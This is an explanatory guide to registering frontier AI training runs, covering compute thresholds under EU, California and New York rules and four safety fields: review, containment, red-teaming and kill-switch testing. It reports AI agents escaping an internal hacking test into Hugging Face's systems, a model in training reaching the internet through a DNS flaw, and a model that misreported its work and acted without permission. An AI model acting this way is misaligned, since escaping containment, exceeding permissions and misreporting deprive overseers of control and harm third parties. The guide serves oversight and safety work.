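# Registering an AI training run: safety review, containment level, red-team status and kill-switch verification

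## What a training run is and what a safety attestation claims

A training run is one continuous use of computing hardware to produce or further train an AI model, from launch to the last saved copy. Before a large run starts, its developer can fill in a registration record stating who reviewed the run's safety, how isolated the hardware is from the outside world, what testers have tried to break, and whether anyone can stop the run. The developer may keep this record in-house or file it with an authority. Each safety statement in the record is an attestation, a signed claim by a named person that a stated condition holds, with the claim's scope, evidence and date.

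The training runs at issue produce frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses that term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, since many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

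### How a frontier model comes about

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other data. Developers measure the computation used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

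The worked examples from here on use an invented run with 7.2e25 FLOP of pre-training (72 followed by 24 zeros), followed by further training in which the model uses tools. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so this run would suit a model with 600 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data. That amount of data is realistic, since some of the models in the family of six open models that *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents had about 22 trillion tokens.

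Many developers now follow pre-training with a stage called mid-training, which uses a larger share of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning (RL) training follows. The model receives a task, such as repairing a broken program. It writes commands, a computer runs them, and the results go back to the model for its next move. At the end, a grader, often another program, scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats, with many copies of the model working at once.

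During a run, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A developer can test a checkpoint, return to it after a hardware failure, or continue training from it. In *K2-Horizon*, every stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. Some checkpoints come very early in training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of what RL reveals about a model's abilities, used checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 from as early as 5 billion tokens into a first stage of 3,896 billion, about 0.1% of the way through. A developer may take a model through several stages in a single run or launch each stage as a separate run.

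Developers usually give a finished model to their own staff before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

### Danger before release

A thief needs only to copy the weights from a checkpoint to have the model, and the developer can't take it back. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that an internal model gives a malicious insider both something worth stealing and a powerful tool for doing damage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing theft by motivated states may be impossible without government help.

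The other danger is that the model itself does something harmful. This is hardly an issue in pre-training, because the model only predicts text that already exists and no computer executes what it produces. When a model is trained with RL or tested using tools, computers do execute its output. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a model still in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring software flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models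 for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

There is little research on such hazards. *The Missing Half* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of what it calls implicit safety risks at training time. It examined eight models, concentrating on RL training with code, and criticizes most other work for looking at models after deployment.

Internal use widens the exposure further. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. A first safety check at public release therefore comes late. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as any use of a model inside the company that provides it, including research on further AI, and finds that both American and European rules are paying it more attention.

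### Why the start of a run is a useful and awkward moment

A developer commits hardware, money and people at the start of a run. Suppose each chip in the example run performs 4e14 useful FLOP a second. Pre-training then takes 50 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for 83 days. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, that costs $100 million, before salaries and any RL training. Somebody has to approve spending on that scale, and whoever does can ask for a safety record first.

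The developer also knows a good deal by then. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that a company could disclose in advance the expected dates, FLOP and capability level, along with a description of the data, including how much of it is biological sequence data. The idea has some formal backing in the commitments that sixteen AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

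Stopping a run later is possible but more expensive. The developer can resume from the last checkpoint, but the example run's idle chips would cost $1.2 million a day, and that would very likely influence whoever had to order the stop.

At the start of a training run, there is no model yet to judge. Anderljung and colleagues list first among the difficulties of regulation that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and in 2023 they called the practice of assessing risk before training "nascent". In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top level on the company's scale of hacking ability. OpenAI based this on preliminary evaluations of the model itself, so a form filed on the first day of the run could not have included the result.

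The same training method can give very different results on different models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that applied the same RL method to two families of open models. Qwen's reasoning improved strongly, while Llama's did not improve at all. The book attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training, which had already instilled habits of self-correction that RL could build on. A reviewer who had only the RL plan would have missed this.

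A registration record can still be useful despite these limits, because most of what a developer can attest on the first day concerns things that already exist: the network, the access rules, the means of stopping the run and the people on call. The developer can also reconsider later whether to proceed. When RL training starts, there is a checkpoint to test, and the developer can try a smaller run before a big one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this approach. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

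### Promise, description and tested claim

An attestation names who is making the claim, so that a checker has someone to question. Its scope specifies which run, machines and stage of training the claim covers. It includes evidence so that a second person can reach their own conclusion, and a date because a safeguard that worked in March may have changed by May.

None of this helps much if the signed sentence is the wrong kind of statement. Safety documents often mix promises, descriptions and tested claims, which are easy to confuse because they can all sound equally firm.

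A promise about future conduct can't be verified on the day of signing, only by watching what the company does later. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, says that if a model reaches the Critical level while still under development, OpenAI will require safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. Such promises can still be legally enforceable. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets the state's Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

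A description sets out how a safeguard works. For example, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, in November 2026. Each job gets an identity number, and the software that generates model output checks that number with a central service at every request. Once someone has terminated the job there, further requests fail. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the longest delay, 35 seconds, and attributes the delay to a cache that handles the volume of requests. An engineer could confirm that this account matches the code without observing the system stop a job. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has disclosed no independent benchmark results for the system's performance under different conditions. The company may have timed the system often, but outsiders have only its description of the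 delay.

A tested claim states who did what to which system, on what day, and what happened. OpenAI made such a claim about its monitoring after it replayed the recorded activity of the July agents through its new monitors. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the point where they had breached Hugging Face. This is better evidence than any description of the monitors, but the test was narrow. OpenAI ran it itself, on an incident it already knew about, and an alert does not by itself stop the agents. Tests also need breadth because safeguards that work alone can be vulnerable in combination, which is why developers test them both singly and together, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

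The distinction between having a shutdown mechanism and testing it also explains how two statements that seem to conflict can both be right. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told the BBC that most major laboratories already have ways to "pull the plug", as Rai reported in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*. Clark also asked whether a third party could verify such a switch. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, said in Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) that he didn't think any company was publicly known to have held the equivalent of a fire drill, which would test such a mechanism.

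For the example run, invented statements about stopping it might look like this:

| Kind of statement | Possible wording | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We will stop the run if a monitor reports an escape." | A confirmed escape after which the run continued |
| Description | "The engineer on call can cut off the run through a central service." | Code or access rights that do not match |
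| Tested claim | "On March 3 the engineer on call cut off a 512-chip rehearsal job. The last output came 41 seconds later." | Logs of that day with a different time, or no such test |

Only the last of these can serve as a kill-switch attestation. The others may belong in the record too, under their own names.

### The four fields

The record has four safety fields.

- The pre-training safety review field names the people who examined the planned run's hazards and safeguards, and gives their decision to start, change or refuse it. (The same term covers the review before an RL run.)
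- The containment level states, on a graded scale, how far the run is isolated from networks, other systems and people.
- The red-team status states what testers playing the part of attackers have attacked, who they were, how much effort they spent and which of their findings remain open.
- The kill-switch verification records a test in which the kill switch, meaning the technical means and the human authority to stop a run and everything it started, stopped a stated target within a stated time.

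As of November 2026, no known law, technical standard or company form requires exactly this combination of safety review, containment level, red-team status and kill-switch verification. New York will register large developers rather than individual runs, according to National Law Review. OpenAI's internal rules come closer. Every research job needs an identity number from Control Room, and Raj reports that a job in which a model works as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting duties for frontier developers in 2023, but the United States still has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, as Cravath, Swaine & Moore explained in an interview for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).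 Bills in Congress would let officials order a shutdown, but when Mother Jones looked at two of them, neither had come to a vote in committee.

Developers don't share a definition of phrases like "containment level 3." Anyone who uses one in a record has to define it there, and readers should look for that definition before interpreting the number.

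## Decide whether the run must be registered and what the record must contain

The developer of the example run has to find out which official filings the run triggers. It also has to write the fuller safety record on its own initiative, because no law now in force requires the four fields. Which filings the run triggers depends mostly on its total FLOP, which the developer can calculate before training starts.

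### The example run in numbers

The example run's pre-training comes to 7.2e25 FLOP, and from here on its other numbers are fixed too. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. It has 400 billion active parameters (the weights that do work on any given token) and it reads 30 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token:

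6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 600 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens mentioned earlier multiply to the same total. An authority that receives only the FLOP figure therefore can't work out how big the model is or how much data it was trained on.

The developer can check the result using the number and speed of the chips. At the earlier rate of 4e14 useful FLOP a second per chip, 50,000 accelerators (the chips that do the training) need 3.6 million seconds (1,000 hours, or about six weeks). The total is still 50 million chip-hours, but at $2.50 per chip-hour instead of the earlier $2, pre-training costs $125 million.

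That rate is below a chip's theoretical peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If each chip's theoretical peak is 1e15 FLOP a second, the example run achieves 40% of it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either of two estimation methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the theoretical peak and the share of the peak achieved. The other method counts operations from the model's design. The guidelines give the six-FLOP rule as an approximation for some dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters in that formula would overstate the compute, so the calculation above uses only active parameters.

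The Commission wants the estimate to be accurate within 30%, with the assumptions written down. For the example run's pre-training, this means the true figure could be anywhere between 5.0e25 and 9.4e25.

### Reinforcement learning can decide whether the law applies

The EU threshold is 1e25 FLOP, while California and New York both use 1e26. Pre-training alone puts the example run at about seven times the EU threshold and 72% of the state threshold, so its status in the two states depends on how much compute later training adds.

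The definitions of a frontier model in California's SB 53 and New York's law both add the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. The policy database AGORA reproduces the California definition in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Suppose the developer plans RL training in which the model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks. Adjusting the weights on those tokens takes six FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.4e25 FLOP, which brings the total to 9.6e25, just under the threshold. Writing the attempts takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, which adds 8e24 and brings the total to 1.04e26, just over the threshold. Neither statute specifies whether writing the attempts counts, though "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes it, since the training can't happen without them.

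The European guidance is more detailed. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the European Commission wants it to count the compute that generated the data, including whatever the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The Commission doesn't name RL attempts in that passage, but the same reasoning would cover them. Several other things stay out of the count:

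- evaluations and red-teaming
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts
- the training of a parent model from which the new one learns by imitation, a technique called distillation

In both states, a "frontier developer" includes someone who has started training a model and *intends* to use the threshold amount of compute. If the example run's developer already plans the RL stage when pre-training starts, it can't wait until the total passes 1e26 to ask whether the law covers it. With a 30% error either way, a total of 1.04e26 could be anywhere from 7.3e25 to 1.35e26. The state laws make no allowance for that error, so it is sensible for a developer this close to the threshold to assume that it is covered.

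### The European notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The company that places the model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will.

The second condition makes this a filing about training runs. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. Suppose the example run's engineers finish such an estimate on February 2 and plan to launch on March 15. The notification is due by February 16, about a month before training starts. A developer whose estimate is below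 the threshold has to keep tracking its actual compute use and notify later if the total is going to cross the threshold.

The filing should give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at that figure. It includes no questions about containment, red-teaming or shutdown.

A developer may add arguments that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class despite its compute, and may support them with forecasts of benchmark results. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats existing or planned mitigations as part of managing the risk, which the developer must do anyway. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Separating whether a run is big enough to worry about from whether the developer has dealt with the worry is useful because a record that combines the two questions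 gives the developer a reason to answer the first one badly.

Those duties include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model and its hardware from attack. The Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and treats it as the same model through all later development by the same developer. So the duty to assess risk covers RL training, but the start of RL doesn't require a new notification. The developer notifies the authority when the hazard is lowest and need not do so again when the model begins to run commands on computers.

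Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use its measures to comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for a framework explaining how signatories manage systemic risk, and a report on each model before it reaches the market. These documents are closer to a safety record than the notification is, although the report is due before release rather than at the start of training.

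The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the Commission's page on the guidelines, its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

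California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, does not require developers to file anything before training. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve, among other criteria, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

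"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use doesn't trigger the report. SB 53 partly covers that gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their framework must also address models that get round oversight. For the example run, an official might learn of a problem through one of these summaries, but the state would have no document about the run on the day it began.

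New York's law is closer to registration in the ordinary sense. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing a frontier model wholly or partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Unusually, this requirement applies before a model is released. National Law Review reports that the state has opened its portal and wants developers to register by January 1, 2027.

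The statement's contents have little to do with safety, however. A developer gives its names and addresses, its significant owners, and three people officials can contact. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. A company could therefore be properly registered and launch ten training runs without the state knowing the date, size or safeguards of any of them. The contacts would still be useful in an emergency. The Infobae article *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul is considering additions to the law, including kill switches.

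Both states prohibit a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A signed attestation that a run is isolated could well be covered by this rule. Attaching evidence to the attestation protects the signer as well as the reader, because it helps to show what was reasonable to believe on the date of signing.

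Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act: OpenAI, Anthropic must register*. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act concerns stopping systems. Another bill, *The Frontier Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier developer in nearly the same words as California.

### Two American schemes that looked harder at training

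Earlier American plans would have required companies to report more about the run itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under the order that would have required a company to report every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 1e26 operations or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then have asked about the planned training, the physical and digital security around it, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests.

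That would have partly covered two of the four fields in advance: containment and red-team status. The rule had a separate trigger for owning a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 1e20 operations a second. The example run's 50,000 chips, at 1e15 each, come to half of that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047's final text covered models that took more than 1e26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The example run's pre-training would have exceeded the cost threshold but not the compute threshold.

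Before starting the initial training of such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for carrying it out, and build the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The bill defined full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. This is more demanding than switching off a training job, because copies of a checkpoint may be running elsewhere in the company. The definition doesn't cover stolen copies, because the developer doesn't control them. The bill required developers to consider that a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

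Even here, the developer only had to have the capability, and could have met this duty with a well-designed system that nobody had tested on a full-size cluster.

| Scheme | Trigger | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Over 1e25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross | FLOP total and method of estimation |
| California SB 53, in force | Over 1e26; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | At deployment, with quarterly summaries on internal use | Risk assessments, results, role of outside evaluators |
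| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 1e26 and over $500 million revenue for registration | Before developing a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| US reporting rule, proposed 2024, never adopted | Over 1e26, under way or planned within six months | Quarterly | Planned training, security, custody of weights, red-team results |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Over 1e26 and over $100 million | Before initial training | Safety protocol, responsible staff, ability to shut down fully |

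### Tell, ask or list

Proposals for something better than the present filings differ mainly in whether the developer has to wait for an answer.

With pre-notification, a company tells someone about the run and proceeds without waiting for approval. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* divides the possible recipients into the public and trusted actors such as the developer's home government. Besides the dates and expected compute, a company could describe what it has done to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. The hope is that governments won't be surprised. Pre-notification is cheap and fast, and a government can introduce it without deciding what a safe run looks like, but the run can go ahead without anyone having read the filing.

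A developer that files a training authorization application may not start the run until it is approved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists pre-approvals, risk assessments and reports on the use of data centres as possible next steps for regulation indexed to compute. The campaign group ControlAI wants a training licence for every run above 1e25 FLOP. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable danger. Of the proposals here, this one comes closest to requiring something like a kill-switch field, but a written procedure is not a test of whether the shutdown works.

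Requiring permission before a run gives the document force, because an empty field can delay $125 million of computing. But officials must then judge a plan before there is a model to examine, and justify any refusal with reasons that would stand up to challenge. If they lack the expertise, they will probably approve any complete document. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, suggested first requiring companies to report runs above a very high threshold and perhaps adding licences later, which would avoid some of these problems. A few years of reports would at least show officials what a normal plan contains.

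A model registry lists models rather than runs. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases where developers would register each qualifying model before public deployment, with no licence and no compulsory safety standard. Each entry would include the model's size, training compute and data, a general description of the hardware, security measures and evaluation results. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year. A company that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its turnover, and businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered.

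That last idea is clever because it makes customers do some of the enforcing, but it doesn't work for a model that has no customers yet. The contents of the registry entry suit a run record quite well, but filing it just before release is too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from an internal test, before such an entry would have been made.

McKernon and colleagues also describe registries in other industries. The closest to a record with attestations is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory names a responsible contact, the agents it will handle, the people with access to them, and its safety and security measures. Inspections then confirm what it has disclosed, and key individuals undergo background checks, whether or not the laboratory has sold anything.

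### Is compute the right trigger?

All the laws in the table start with a threshold for the computing used to train a model. An obvious objection is that regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, and FLOP only measure how much computation went into it.

Training compute doesn't always match a model's ability. Better methods get more ability from the same compute. The European rules don't count the compute used to train a distilled model's parent, so a capable model can have a modest total. The relation between compute and ability also changes from year to year. GPT-4, at about 2e25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. A threshold that covers only the leading models today may soon cover dozens of ordinary ones.

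RL makes the objection much stronger. A further RL run of 1e24 FLOP on the example model, with access to a command line and part of the network, would use 1.4% as much compute as pre-training and, if counted alone, reach a tenth of the European threshold. But computers execute the model's output during the RL run, so ranking the two runs by FLOP would make pre-training look more dangerous when it is the safer one. Equal RL compute doesn't imply equal gains either, as the experiment with Qwen and Llama showed.

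The gap is wider when another company does the RL. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's test, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 2.4e25 FLOP. A company that obtained the weights could run the 1e24 FLOP exercise 23 times and stay below that threshold. The test is only indicative, but a busy compliance officer will apply it.

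Some critics would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for covering companies based on characteristics such as annual spending on AI research or compute. Every run inside a covered company would then be covered, including small RL runs, but a small company with a powerful model could be missed. A developer could also split into several legal entities to avoid coverage. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) tries to close this loophole by treating legal entities that formally collaborate on a model as one developer. California and New York already combine the two approaches, using compute to determine who is a frontier developer and revenue to determine who has the heavier duties.

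Defenders of compute thresholds treat FLOP as an indirect measure of danger. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* bases the case on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers add parameters, data and training compute. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Most importantly, they can estimate it before the run, whereas a law based on measured capabilities could apply only afterward.

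By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider this trade-off when it does. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the factors it must weigh include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of dangerousness would do poorly on all three today.

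Chemical regulation is a helpful comparison. According to McKernon and colleagues, the EU requires companies to register any substance they manufacture or import above one tonne a year. The threshold determines who must register, and what happens next depends on the safety data they submit. The threshold doesn't measure toxicity, since a gram of one chemical can be lethal while a tonne of another is harmless.

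Compute can be used to decide which pre-training runs to register. It is less suitable for RL, where the small runs may be the hazardous ones and the developer already has a checkpoint it can test. A developer that keeps its own record should therefore use the legal thresholds only for legal filings. It should also create a new record, or a new version of the old one, for any run in which a model at or near the frontier can execute commands, however much compute the run uses.

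### The blank form

The simplest registration forms would be almost worthless, although an official could process thousands of them. They would have only four questions: whether someone has reviewed the run, whether it is contained, whether a red team has attacked it, and whether the kill switch works.

A developer could honestly tick "yes" based on the invented March 3 test, even though the rehearsal job used only 512 chips, about 1% of the example run's 50,000. Another might tick "yes" after stopping a full-size run along with every program its agents had started on other machines. A third might tick "yes" because it did the same a year ago, before it replaced the network. The reader would see the same answer from all three. If the switch later failed, nobody could say which statement was false, because the record would not show exactly what the developer had claimed.

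"No" is hardly more informative. It could mean that the switch failed, that nobody tried it, or that the run doesn't need one because it is small and has no tools. A form that blocks the run on "no" and allows it on "yes" also gives people an incentive to test less and interpret more generously.

A better form starts with the facts about the run that all the safety claims depend on:

- the run's name and the checkpoint it starts from
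- the stages it covers, including planned RL
- expected FLOP, with the method and the margin of error
- number, type and location of the accelerators
- planned start and end dates
- the tools and networks the model will be able to use
- the laws that apply, and why

For the last item, National Law Review advises developers to write a coverage memorandum that records their computing assumptions, their group's revenue, their connection to New York and any exceptions they rely on. The example run's memorandum would have to explain the 8e24 FLOP spent on writing RL attempts, because the run's position under state law depends on that compute.

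Each of the four safety fields then has the same seven entries. The form below contains instructions where a developer would put answers.

| Entry | Safety review | Containment level | Red-team status | Kill-switch verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The decision: start, change or refuse | The level, with its definition written out | What testers attacked and what remains open | What stopped, and how fast |
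| Scope | Stages and hazards examined | Machines, networks and people inside the boundary | Systems and checkpoints tested; those left out | Number of chips, jobs and outside processes in the test |
| Evidence | Documents read, objections raised | Network settings, access lists, results of escape attempts | Test logs, hours spent, list of findings | Timed logs from the systems that stopped |
| Tester | Reviewers and their ties to the project | Whoever tried to get across the boundary | Red-team members and their employer | Whoever gave the order, and whoever timed it |
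| Signatory | A person able to refuse the run | The person in charge of the infrastructure | The person who accepts the open findings | The person with authority to stop the run |
| Date | Day of the decision | Day of the last check | First and last day of testing | Day and hour of the test |
| Void if | The plan, compute or data changes materially | Anyone adds a connection, tool or group of users | The model or its safeguards change | The hardware, software or staff rota changes |

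The tester and the signatory should be different people wherever possible. The tester reports what happened, and the signatory accepts responsibility for relying on that report. When one engineer does both, the record depends on one person, usually someone whose own project is waiting for the chips.

A yes/no form has no equivalent of the last row, which is probably the one developers will most want to leave vague. Teams in a hurry can argue over what counts as a "material change", so the conditions should be concrete enough for software to detect. The example run's record could say that the review lapses if expected compute rises above 1.2e26 FLOP, and that the kill-switch test lapses if the run moves to more than 50,000 accelerators or if the RL environment gains access to an outside service. If an engineer opens such a connection on April 20, the March 3 test no longer supports the claim,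 and someone has to repeat it.

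## Review the run's safety before it starts

The example run gets two safety reviews, one before pre-training starts on March 15 and one before RL training in May. In each, the reviewers forecast what the model will be able to do, list the hazards, examine the training material, set out the safeguards and debate the remaining risk before they decide. They have no model to test in March, but in May they can test the last pre-training checkpoint.

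OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases outline in some detail what the May review could look like. They deal with technical safeguards, operating practice and incident investigation. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, they cover only RL training, so they are less help with the March review.

### Forecast what the model will be able to do

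Smaller runs predict one quantity well: the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases. Suppose the developer first trains three small models with 7.2e21, 7.2e22 and 7.2e23 FLOP, and their losses are 2.30, 2.14 and 2.01. Text is never fully predictable, so assume that 1.50 of the loss is unavoidable. The avoidable part is then 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, shrinking by a fifth each time compute grows tenfold:

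loss = 1.50 + 0.80 × 0.8ⁿ

Here n is the number of tenfold increases in compute over the smallest run. For the full run, n = 4, so the forecast is 1.83. The three small runs together use 1.1% of the full run's compute and cost about $1.4 million.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But a safety reviewer wants to know whether the model will be able to do things like break into a server, and nobody can tell that from its predicted loss.

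Suppose three small models each make 200 attempts at a set of hacking tasks and succeed 0, 0 and 4 times. Four successes is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Two zeros and one imprecise rate are not enough to predict the full model's success rate, which might be 10% or 60%. RL training will then change that rate by an amount that may depend on mid-training, as it seems to have done with Qwen and Llama.

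Reviewers also can't assume that a new model will behave at least as well as its predecessor. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

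No developer is known to publish its forecasts of dangerous abilities next to the later results, so outsiders can't tell how accurate those forecasts have been. It seems safer to record a range and plan for its bad end. In March, the reviewers could record a forecast of 10% to 60% on the hacking tasks, require safeguards adequate for 60%, and schedule the same test for checkpoints a quarter of the way and halfway through pre-training.

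*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' policies by the research organisation METR, includes timetables for evaluation, for example before deployment and during training. Another common element is the intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's capabilities. This matters a lot for a half-trained checkpoint, which has never used tools and will look harmless unless the testers first give it some practice with them.

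By May the developer can measure the checkpoint's abilities directly, but it has to forecast the effect of RL. It can get some idea from a short RL run, much as OpenAI did while holding back its largest run.

### List the ways the run could do harm

The example run's list of pre-training risks includes theft of the weights, misuse by insiders and poisoned data. The model may also learn about biological weapons, but this knowledge becomes dangerous only when somebody can query the model.

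RL adds the risk that the model itself does harm. An agent may escape its sandbox, the isolated environment where its commands run. Training may also teach the model to cheat and to hide the cheating.

Reviewers can easily overlook how the model's output will be used. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' work. If the May checkpoint grades another team's RL run and later turns out to be misaligned, the damage has spread to a second model. OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model and undo the effects, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines.

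The hazards on the list should be specific enough to argue about. Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* how his team identified nine pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, then wrote a couple of pages on why the risk from each was low. The team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. This takes more writing, but it lets a critic challenge one claim without having to refute the whole document.

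How severe a harm must be to go on the list also matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than that, so a review using this definition would have had no reason to mention it. For this reason, the example run's list includes any unauthorised access to someone else's computer.

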